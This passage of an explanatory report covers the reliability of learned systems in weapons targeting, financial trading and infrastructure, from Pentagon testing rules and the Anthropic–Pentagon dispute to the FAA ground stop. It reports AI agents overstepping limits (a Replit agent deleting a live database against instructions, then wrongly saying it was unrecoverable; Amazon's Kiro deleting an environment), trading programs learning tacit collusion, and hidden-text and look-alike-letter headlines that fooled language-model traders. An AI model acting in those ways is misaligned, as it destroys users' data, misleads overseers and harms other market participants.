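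In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office published a survey of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on six projects had identified risks in using them in operations, and officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The survey does not show how often the systems are wrong, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

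How much these systems decide is also disputed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an unpublished US doctrine, approved in April 2026, that anticipates systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it. The doctrine also says that future wars may require fully autonomous systems. An official responded that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

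The most serious allegations concern Israel's war in Gaza. In 2024 the magazine +972 quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said a program called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said it was wrong in about 10% of cases and that they sometimes spent only 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helped analysts combine information. Prompt Media's Romanian report *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) points out that programs like Lavender help people choose targets and are not themselves autonomous weapons.

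If the officers' account is accurate, that distinction protected people less than it might seem to. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general quoted by Task & Purpose, considers it critical whether AI supports the process that leads to a strike or controls it. But the Patriot crew in Kuwait was also formally in control. Human approval is a useful safeguard only if the person has time to look and has another source of information.

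### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment by deciding where, when and against what to activate a weapon, so a person does not have to approve every target.

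Testing has to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will:

- work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy that adapts and takes countermeasures
- complete an attack within the time and area that its commander and operators intended, and otherwise stop or ask an operator
- be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures

Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour that emerges from the system. After deployment, the armed forces must watch for changes in the surroundings or the data that could cause failures. By that standard, they should review a Patriot battery's criteria when thousands of friendly flights start passing around it.

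Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and again before the armed forces put them into service. The main exception is for defences like Phalanx, which protect bases, ships and vehicles from attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. An operator must be able to stop these defences, and they may target only equipment, not people. They must still meet the testing requirements. For other weapons, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent.

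The directive covers more of a weapon's use than DO-178, the airliner software standard, covers of an aircraft's, but it is less specific about how much evidence is enough. It specifies no failure rate, number of trials or measure of coverage, and leaves officials to set minimum thresholds. It defines minimising failures as reaching acceptable levels of risk, not as avoiding risk by never firing.

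Two of its requirements are hard to meet together in a learned component. Before a weapon enters service, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behaviour. Testers must then check that each change has not weakened critical safety features. Retraining a network can change how it classifies any image, so faster corrections leave testers less time to find out what else has changed.

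The Pentagon has also had fewer people to do this work. From May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to GAO findings reported in Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The office later regained some of its staff.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, described in Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, also requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The deadline passed in early September, but as of early December the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. Senator Ruben Gallego had asked how the update would prevent friendly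 fire. He warned that an enemy might trigger such incidents by manipulating systems the military had deployed in a hurry (Gallego, 2026).

The Pentagon is preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it should begin operating by October 2027. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, its planners say the military will decide which systems to buy in quantity based on how they perform in competitions, exercises and combat. Combat is the most realistic test available, and the armed forces have always corrected software in the field, as Parnas observed. But if a weapon first encounters a certain kind of civilian vehicle in combat, the military may discover that the weapon misclassifies it only after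 the vehicle has been destroyed.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two later disagreed over its terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

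In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He did not rule them out permanently and said they might become important for national defence. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk and began removing Claude from its systems.

The Pentagon's concern about reliability was that Claude might not work when the military needed it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes an appeals court's finding that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the department considered authorised. The court noted that Anthropic acknowledged building restrictions into the model. It accepted that the company might have noble intentions but held that the law depends on what a supplier does,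 not why.

That ruling, on 25 September, was 2–1 for the Pentagon. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not treat a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In August, a judge in San Francisco had found a separate designation unlawful and concluded that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it. The appeals court left that decision in place and put its own ruling on hold. At the end of September, Anthropic was considering another appeal.

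The courts were deciding what the government could lawfully do to a supplier, so neither ruling settles whether a language model could reliably control a weapon. The same model could refuse a legitimate order on one occasion and pick the wrong target on another, and a commander needs to know how often each would happen. Removing the supplier's restrictions might reduce refusals, but it would not make the model better at recognising targets.

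Users can plan for a restriction they know about more easily than for a hidden change in behaviour. Trump's June order tries to prevent both by requiring contracts that bar companies from disabling, degrading or materially modifying an AI system that the government relies on. Such contracts address deliberate changes by a supplier, but not unintended behaviour produced by training, like the poor work on safety research that OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra.

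### Two more years of talks in Geneva

From 16 to 20 November 2026, countries met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty has no rules specifically for autonomous weapons. After more than ten years of discussion, a group of government experts had agreed in September on possible elements of a new instrument, but not on whether it would be binding.

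The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts all others, the Turkish broadcaster Anews reported. The laws of war already require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The Red Cross argues that commanders will struggle to follow these rules if they cannot predict or limit what a weapon will do.

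Other governments consider the existing law adequate. It applies to every weapon, whatever its technology, and forbids indiscriminate attacks, so on this view a commander who releases a weapon with unforeseeable effects among civilians is already breaking the law. States and commanders remain responsible because they cannot transfer legal responsibility to a machine. A new treaty would also have to define lethal autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that there is no internationally agreed definition.

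The main weakness of this position is that existing law does not specify how much a commander must know about a weapon's behaviour, or what tests would establish it. Two armies could both claim to comply after very different amounts of testing. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) argued that states should agree on binding limits before these weapons become entrenched in military practice.

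About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and that the conference settled on "develop". The experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding.

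### Can "unpredictable" be given a test?

In 2021 the Red Cross described unpredictable autonomous weapons as those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. To enforce a ban on them, governments would have to agree on what "sufficiently" means.

Determinism would be a poor test, since even a deterministic network can surprise a commander when it receives a new image. Banning any component whose rules nobody can read would be stricter, but it would allow the criteria that misidentified the Tornado, because people could read them. It would also ban a network whose rules nobody could read, even if it made far fewer mistakes than those criteria.

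A test could set a maximum error rate instead. To show with 95% confidence that a network mistakes fewer than one truck in 1,000 for a missile launcher, testers would have to run it on about 3,000 trucks without one such mistake, according to the formula for failure-free testing. That is feasible, but the result applies only to trucks and conditions like those in the test. If all 3,000 trucks were tested in dry weather, the result would be little evidence of how the network performs in snow, or against an enemy that disguises its launchers as trucks.

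Even when a weapon's error rate is correct, its danger also depends on how many objects it could mistake for a target. Suppose a drone with one warhead searches for launchers and mistakes one truck in 1,000 for a launcher. Along a desert road with five trucks and no launcher, it has about a 0.5% chance of attacking a truck. In a city with 5,000 trucks and no launcher, the chance is over 99% if its errors are independent. A list of banned models could not capture this difference, because the drone and its software are the same in both places.

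A workable test would therefore have to cover the weapon together with its use. The directive comes close to this by requiring a weapon to work as anticipated and to stay within a set time and area, so somebody has to write down beforehand what they expect. A timer and a map boundary are also simple enough for engineers to check like other hand-written code, provided an enemy cannot falsify the weapon's position. They limit where a mistake can happen, and tests in similar surroundings indicate how likely one is inside the boundary.

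Governments would still have to choose an acceptable chance of a wrong attack, and they might set a different one for a tank in the desert than for a person in a town. They would also have trouble checking each other's weapons. Inspectors can count launchers, but a country can replace a weapon's software overnight. It also has good reason to keep the targeting criteria secret, because an enemy who knew them could evade or trigger the weapon. A treaty might therefore have to rely largely on each country's own testers.

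## 2024 to 2026: Learned trading systems and the risk that they act alike

Trading programs are harder to test realistically than weapons, because they trade largely against other firms' programs, which their owners cannot inspect and which react to their orders. In the Flash Crash of 2010, programs that mostly worked as designed drove prices down together. Economists and regulators now worry that learned programs could do the same, and that their owners would be even less able to predict what would trigger the selling.

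### How much trading is learned?

Nobody publishes a reliable figure for the share of trading done by learned systems. Citing an earlier report, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, says that "algorithmic trading based on machine learning" accounts for 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. That figure is close to common estimates for all algorithmic trading, including programs with fixed rules, which already carried out most US share trading in 2010. It therefore probably counts those programs too, and the learned share is likely to be much smaller.

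The learned share also depends on which tasks one counts. Firms use learned models to look for patterns that predict prices, to judge whether news is good or bad for a company, and to split large orders into small ones. The Canadian bank RBC has offered clients an order-splitting program trained by reinforcement learning since 2020. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech by a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, described firms that used deep learning to find trading signals but left the decision of what to buy or sell to simpler, more predictable programs that took those signals as input.

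Firms were still cautious about autonomous AI agents in 2026. A survey published in October by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, found that 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, mostly to support human decisions, and that 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% used agents, or planned to, for tasks such as executing trades, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Only 105 firms answered the full survey, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe those firms, not the whole sector. But other reports also describe caution. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article.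 Traders interviewed by St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, gave the risk of rogue agents as one reason they expected to keep their jobs for a while.

JPMorgan has nevertheless run a pilot with the South Korean company Hyundai Card in which one company's agent requested a currency trade from the other's. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *JP Morgan* (2026) reports that the two companies plan tests in early 2027 in which several agents negotiate and pay each other. A JPMorgan executive said that building the technology had been fairly simple compared with setting its rules and limits.

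The survey's questions about agents don't cover older kinds of learned component, such as a model that a market maker's program uses to predict a price one second ahead. Firms have little reason to reveal how many such components they run.

### Ten funds that sell at nearly the same point

Models trained on similar data may sell at similar times, even if no firm has copied another. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Ten funds own the same share. Each has a model that sells the fund's holding once the price falls by a certain amount, and each sale lowers the price by another percentage point. Then bad news lowers the price by 5%.

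If the funds are set to sell at different price falls, such as 4%, 8%, 12% and so on up to 40%, only the first fund sells. Its sale leaves the price down 6%, which isn't enough to trigger the next fund at 8%, so the selling stops.

Now suppose the models have learned from the same price history and the selling points lie close together, at 5%, 5.5%, 6% and so on up to 9.5%:

| Total fall in price | Funds that sell at this point |
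|---|---|
| 5% | 1 |
| 6% | 2 more |
| 8% | 4 more |
| 12% | The last 3 |
| 15% | None left |

The same news now causes a fall of 15% instead of 6%. Every fund sells the same amount as in the first case, and none breaks its own limits. Portfolio insurance worked in much the same way in 1987, but anyone who knew the formula could estimate how much the funds using it still had to sell. The owner of a learned model has to run it to find the point at which it sells, and cannot run the other nine funds' models.

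Hall expected trading models to become more alike, because once firms agree on the best design and every model can take in all the readable data, nobody has a financial reason to pay for a different kind. Investors also move money to whatever has performed best, so the alternatives lose their funding. As more money follows one strategy, firms have to borrow more to keep up their returns, which makes them more sensitive to a shock. Hall called this an intuition and accepted that learned traders might be as diverse as human ones.

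The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* describes a study of nearly a million holdings of institutional funds by Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen of New York University. They found that portfolios had become more similar as AI spread, especially at firms that used it more. Their model suggests that a profitable signal could now lose half its extra return in about 18 months, compared with five to seven years before. But a few technology companies grew enormously over the same period, and funds would have crowded into their shares even without AI. Firms that adopt AI early may also prefer technology shares.

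In another experiment, four popular AI models all made the same mistake of taking far too much risk. The investment firm Elm Partners gave them advance copies of newspaper front pages and had them bet on shares and government bonds. The volatility of their returns was 20% to 40%, while the range recommended for their imaginary investor was about 7% to 15%.

But models trained on the same data don't always behave alike. D'Amour's image classifiers, for example, scored alike on ordinary photographs but not on distorted ones. Trading models might likewise agree on calm days and disagree in a crisis, which would reduce the risk of firms all trading the same way. Firms that rent the same company's model don't get this benefit, because they share its parameters. In the British survey, three suppliers accounted for 54% of the firms' relationships with AI model providers. According to ifeng.com,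 only 24% of firms said they understood their outside suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances.

### A run on a simulated fund

In research published by the European Central Bank (ECB), Anand and colleagues tested how two kinds of AI would behave in a panic. They simulated a mutual fund whose investors were independent AI programs. Each investor had to decide whether to stay invested or redeem its shares, which means selling them back to the fund. The researchers varied the economic fundamentals, meaning how well the fund's investments were really doing, and measured the fraction of investors that redeemed.

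Some of the investors used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimate of what each action pays in each situation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and then corrects the estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

Here α sets the size of the correction. (If an action also affects later rounds, the result includes an estimate of what those rounds will pay.)

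The other investors were large language models. They received a description of the situation in a prompt and did not learn from round to round.

The Q-learning investors all redeemed, even when fundamentals were strong and they had no reason to. None of the language models redeemed when fundamentals were strong. When fundamentals were intermediate, some of the language models redeemed, and the researchers could not easily predict how many.

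The Q-learning result comes from what psychologists call the hot stove effect, named after a cat that burns itself once and never sits on a stove again, even a cold one. Suppose staying invested pays $1.20 nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time, when the fund defaults. Staying then pays $1.08 on average, which is better than redeeming for a certain $1. If a program with α at 0.2 has correctly estimated the value of staying at $1.08, a single default cuts its estimate to about $0.86, and it starts redeeming. Redeeming gives it no new information about staying. It would need three successful rounds of staying to raise the estimate above $1 again, and it will stay only when it happens to experiment. A program therefore takes much longer to correct a mistaken preference for redeeming than a mistaken preference for staying.

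Developers could weaken the effect by making the program experiment more. Experiments in a simulator lose no money, but each experiment with real money risks another default.

The language models had a different problem. They were identical and had identical instructions, but they formed different expectations of what the others would do. Those expectations matter at intermediate fundamentals, where economic theory allows two outcomes. Staying in the fund is the best choice if everyone else stays, but if everyone else redeems, the fund has to sell assets at bad prices and whoever stays bears the loss. The prompt gave no basis for expecting one outcome over the other.

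That counts against the simplest version of the worry about shared models, in which a thousand copies of one model all sell at once. When the researchers then gave each language model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fundamentals, the models' expectations became more similar, and they took the same action. The information made no difference to the Q-learning programs. Real investors usually have some private information, so language models that invest in real markets may act more alike than those in the basic experiment.

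The experiment used a game with one decision, and trading firms' systems are more elaborate than a Q-learning table. The results are good evidence that the way a program learns can by itself cause a run, but poor evidence about how likely a run is.

### Collusion without a word

Learning trapped the fund's programs in a result that was bad for all of them, but it can also lead programs to a result that benefits them at the expense of everyone they trade with. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025) took a standard economic model of a stock market and replaced its well-informed traders with Q-learning programs. The simulated market also had investors who traded at random and a market maker who set prices. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but they learned to hold back their orders and earned more than they would have by competing.

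Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Two traders know that a share priced at $100 is really worth $112. Every 1,000 shares they buy between them raises the price by $2, and both pay the final price. Each can buy 1,500 or 2,000 shares. The table gives one trader's profit:

| | Rival buys 1,500 | Rival buys 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Trader buys 1,500 | $9,000 | $7,500 |
| Trader buys 2,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 |

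The larger order earns a trader more whatever the rival does, so in a single round both traders buy 2,000 shares and make $8,000 each. If both placed the smaller order, they would make $9,000 each, but the price would stop at $106 instead of $108, further from the true value. The people who sold to them would get less, and everyone who uses the share price as information would have a less accurate guide to what the share is worth.

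Dou and colleagues found two ways in which programs end up holding back. One works when there is little random trading, so that the price reveals what a rival did. Each program's table includes the last price, so it can learn one response to $106 and another to $107. Early in training, both programs act almost at random, and eventually one of them buys heavily after a high price. The best reply to a rival that does this is also to buy heavily, which earns $8,000 instead of $7,500, so the response reinforces itself once it has appeared. A program that then tries a large order at $106 gains $1,000 in that round but loses $1,000 in every round of heavy buying that follows. The heavy buying in effect punishes it for competing, although nobody wrote a rule for this. If the heavy buying lasts more than one round, the program's estimate for the large order drops below its estimate for the small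 one, and both programs settle on 1,500 shares.

The other way works when random trading hides what the rival did, and it is another case of the hot stove effect. Suppose other investors' orders move the price by $3 in either direction. That changes the profit on 2,000 shares by $6,000 and on 1,500 shares by $4,500, so bad luck hurts the larger order more. After a few unlucky rounds, a program stops placing large orders and never learns that the poor results were only bad luck. After a few lucky rounds, it would have kept placing them and corrected its estimate. Both programs have this bias, so both drift towards small orders and make more money, even though neither is sophisticated enough to punish the other.

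There are good reasons to doubt that this happens in real markets yet. Experiments of this kind typically take hundreds of thousands of rounds or more, with the same rivals and rules throughout, and a real market would change long before then. A new competitor that trades aggressively could also take the profits. But firms can train programs in simulators, where it is easy to run many rounds, and language models may not need this training. In a 2024 study by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, language models that set prices for competing sellers quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level. Dou and Goldstein have since studied a more active strategy, in which well-informed AI traders coordinate to exploit investors who buy because prices are rising, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026).

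### Headlines with the wrong letters

Programs that read the same news can also make the same mistake if somebody tampers with that news. Advije Rizvani, Giovanni Apruzzese and Pavel Laskov of the University of Liechtenstein built ten trading models that used language models to judge whether headlines were good or bad for a share. All ten made money over the 14 months to April 2025. The researchers then altered some headlines in ways a person would hardly notice, and the changes fooled every model. In the worst case reported by The Straits Times, tampering aimed at one share on one day cut a model's total return by about 18 percentage points, because the first wrong decision affected later ones.

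Some of the changes replaced a letter with a near-identical one from another alphabet. Computers store the Latin "a" as character number 97 and the Cyrillic letter that looks like it as number 1072. A company's name with one Cyrillic letter looks normal on a screen, but a language model receives a different sequence of characters and may not recognize the company. Other headlines contained hidden text that the model read but a person would not see.

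These are adversarial examples, like the altered photographs, but they are easier to stop. A few lines of hand-written code can replace look-alike letters and delete hidden text before a headline reaches the model. Such a filter would not catch a false headline in ordinary letters. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and US shares briefly lost about $136 billion in value, though no language models were involved.

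An attacker would first have to get the altered headline into a source that trading firms use. If several firms read that source with similar models, one headline could mislead them all, a common-mode failure across companies that consider themselves independent. In 2024, Hall raised the related possibility that a tiny change in market prices might flip a model from "buy" to "strong sell". An observer could not easily tell whether the model had made an error or found something real in the prices.

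### The Bank of England's changing position

On 1 April 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI, such as agents, "in a manner that would present systemic risk". Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor responsible for financial stability, reported this to a parliamentary committee that had accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). She rejected the accusation but added that the risk could grow rapidly.

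By the end of June, Breeden (2026) was suggesting in *Agents of change* that markets might need something like circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. If agents respond to the same triggers in similar ways, they could make a sell-off worse. The Bank had long maintained that its existing rules were enough, and CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* described the speech as a possible change of course. However, the speech only listed options, and the Bank has not proposed a rule.

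In November, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of bids and offers that other investors rely on, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. The committee still considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited. It also accepted that agents could cause harm even if each one did what its owner intended, as Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports.

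The April judgement and the November warnings are compatible because both describe a risk that depends on what firms do next. The survey suggests that few firms plan to hand over trading decisions within a year.

### Checking ten firms one at a time

Most existing rules apply to one firm at a time. Since 2018, EU technical standards drafted by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) have required algorithmic trading firms to test their programs, including under stressed conditions, and to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. The US market access rule requires each broker to check its own orders, and such checks would have stopped Knight Capital's router.

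They would not have found anything wrong with the ten funds. Each fund's limit was sensible, and each sale moved the price by only one percentage point. If a regulator asked all ten what they would do after a 5% fall, nine would truthfully answer "nothing". The regulator would have to add the effect of the one sale to the fall, ask again at 6%, and keep going. The Bank of England has run exercises like this with people, in several rounds so that firms could respond to what the others had done. With learned models, a regulator could in principle run thousands of rounds overnight.

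The Bank is working towards this with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and Germany's Bundesbank. In Project Logos, they have AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market and look for design features that lead the agents to herd. So far they have studied agents built for this research. To test the real market, regulators would need firms' actual models, which are among their most valuable secrets, and new copies after every update. Any one regulator would also lack authority over many of the firms.

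A market-wide trading halt works without any of that information. In the example of the ten funds, a halt after a 7% fall would have come when only three had sold, and would have given people time to look for buyers. A halt works best if it depends only on prices, as the existing circuit breakers do. A switch that turned off only AI programs would need someone to decide within seconds that AI had caused the fall, and investigators still disagree about what caused the 2010 flash crash. The switch might also remove programs that were buying.

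Collusion would not trigger a trading halt, because it keeps the price slightly wrong without making it jump. A reviewer who examined only one of the two programs would see it place modest orders to avoid moving the price, as a careful trader should. To find the punishment, someone would have to run both programs together, add a third that competes hard, and see whether the first two respond with a burst of heavy buying. Programs that hold back only because of early bad luck might not respond at all.

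## 2025 to November 2026: AI writes and repairs the code, and a month of outages

A learned component can affect infrastructure without controlling it. Language models now write ordinary programs, search existing ones for flaws and, when used as agents, change settings on live systems. In November 2026 a run of large outages, including the longest halt to US air traffic since September 2001, led people to ask whether AI was making infrastructure less stable. Officials found no sign of rogue AI, but some blamed a rush to fix flaws that AI had found.

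### Programs written by a model

A language model writes programs as explicit instructions, much like hand-written code. If a model wrote the three-line altitude alarm, an engineer could read and test it without knowing why the model produced those lines. Under DO-178, the manufacturer would still have to link each line to a requirement and a test.

The difficulty is that AI can write code faster than people can review it. In April 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, estimated that software had written 20% to 30% of the code in the company's repositories. An agent can produce 1,000 lines in minutes, but a reviewer who checks 300 lines an hour needs over three hours to read them. A company can save that time by having a model review the code and write the tests as well. The models that write and review the code may then misinterpret the specification in the same way, as the coding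 agents did in the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment.

A 2025 survey of software developers by Google's DORA team found that teams using more AI released changes faster, but their releases were less stable. The survey data are self-reported, and teams that adopt AI early may take more risks anyway. When companies explain an outage, they rarely say whether a person or a model wrote the faulty code.

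### Agents with access to live systems

An AI agent's command to a live system takes effect immediately, and nobody reads it first unless the operator requires approval. Two outages caused by such commands are well documented, and both were small.

In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, after he had told it to make no more changes. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating development databases from live ones.

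In December 2025 a tool that shows Amazon's cloud customers their costs went down in one of the company's two cloud regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported that the outage lasted 13 hours, after Amazon's coding agent Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, which had given an engineer broader permissions than intended, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. It then required a second person to review access to live systems.

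Amazon was right about the remedy, because limiting permissions works whether a person or an AI agent issues the command. Its explanation of the cause is less convincing. The permissions allowed the deletion, but the agent chose it, and few engineers would delete a live environment to make a routine change.

Reports of larger disruptions by agents are harder to check. In a letter to the White House on 18 November, two US senators listed "rogue AI disrupting banking services" among recent incidents, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). The coverage does not name a bank. The best-known case, the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, was a break-in, not an outage.

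### The ground stop of 13 November

L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, was replacing old copper lines with fibre. On 21 October one of its technicians tried to install a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and failed, according to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*. The technician came back on Friday 13 November and installed the router even though it would not configure properly. The main fibre line also had a fault that the technician did not know about.

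The router then began flooding the network with messages. Another new router, which had been working for about three weeks at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, did the same. The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. The older routers became unstable, and from about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, radar and radio were unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that control high-altitude traffic.

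The FAA stopped departures nationwide at 3:54 p.m., according to IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air. Controllers still had some radio frequencies and radar feeds, and every aircraft landed safely. Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that an FAA employee helped trace the trouble to El Dorado hours after it began. L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and a second site, the network stabilized, and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m.

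Two reported details may explain how a thousand attempts in four or five seconds, a seemingly low rate of 200 to 250 a second, could stop a country's air traffic. Hindustan Times cites people familiar with an FAA briefing who said some of the equipment was already running over capacity. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy also described a "loop of data", and a loop can turn a small number of messages into many.

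The FAA has not published a full technical account, but such a loop generally works like this. Suppose routers A, B and C are all connected to each other, and each passes a broadcast message on to every neighbour except the one it came from. A sends a message to B and C. B passes its copy to C, and C passes its copy to B. Both copies then return to A, which sends them round again. Unless something removes them, the two copies circulate forever in opposite directions. If A sends one new message a second, 7,200 copies are circulating after an hour. Engineers normally prevent this by blocking one of the links or by giving each message a limited life.

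One of the FAA's first precautions was to turn off broadcasting on the two routers that had started the flood and on about 60 similar ones. The collapse of AT&T's network in 1990 had also spread through messages between working machines.

### Three explanations

Over three days, the people responsible for the network gave Congress and the public three explanations:

| Who | Date | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
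| L3Harris | 30 November | Two types of router were incompatible, and the recent change from copper to fibre made this worse |
| Bryan Bedford, head of the FAA | 1 December | The technician forced through the installation on a faulty fibre line, and the flood spread over a backup copper line |
| Sean Duffy | 2 December | L3Harris misconfigured the router, which sent data round in a loop, and did not monitor the network properly |

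Juniper made the new routers, and its owner, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, said the one in Arkansas had worked as the installer configured it (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Cisco, which made the old routers, said L3Harris had enabled a broadcasting feature on Juniper routers at the edge of the network, when routers with that feature belong nearer the centre. Cisco also said L3Harris had prolonged the trouble by detecting it slowly.

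These explanations can all be true, because they concern different steps. The line fault may explain why the installation went wrong, the configuration may explain why messages looped, and the age of the Cisco routers may explain why they could not handle them. Bedford's explanation is incomplete, since a damaged line in Arkansas does not by itself explain why a router in Texas also flooded the network. A setting that both routers shared would explain that better. Bedford also acknowledged "a dormant vulnerability" in the network's design.

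The sharpest disagreement is over the word "incompatible". Duffy and Cisco both said the two types of router can work together if somebody integrates them properly. L3Harris has asked Cisco for a software change that would prevent a repeat. If routers work together under one configuration and bring down the network under another, engineers could call that an incompatibility or a misconfiguration. L3Harris has reason to prefer "incompatibility", and Cisco and Duffy's department have reason to prefer "misconfiguration".

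Senator Maria Cantwell asked Duffy why this installation had failed after 68 others had caused no trouble, AVweb reports. But 68 successes are weak evidence that an installation is safe, because by the formula for failure-free testing they rule out only a failure rate above about one in 23. They would also be little evidence about an installation on a faulty line if none of the 68 had involved one. The UK's flight-planning software had handled over 15 million plans before one disabled it in 2023.

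Better monitoring might have shortened the ground stop, regardless of what started the flood. In November 2009, a router upgrade by the company that later became L3Harris also disrupted flights across the country. An FAA report on that disruption found that a system for warning engineers about overloaded routers had failed.

The network's logs could show the order of events on 13 November, but L3Harris and the government disagree about who has had access to them. Duffy told senators on 2 December that L3Harris had not handed them over. The company replied that FAA officials had full access and began reading the logs at the company's headquarters on 14 November, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. Both statements would be accurate if the officials could read the logs there but not take copies. Bedford said the FAA had also been unable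 to interview the technician, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate the company and audit the FAA's oversight of it.

### How many flights?

Reports of the number of cancelled flights range from about 9,000 to more than 18,000, mainly because they cover different days and operators.

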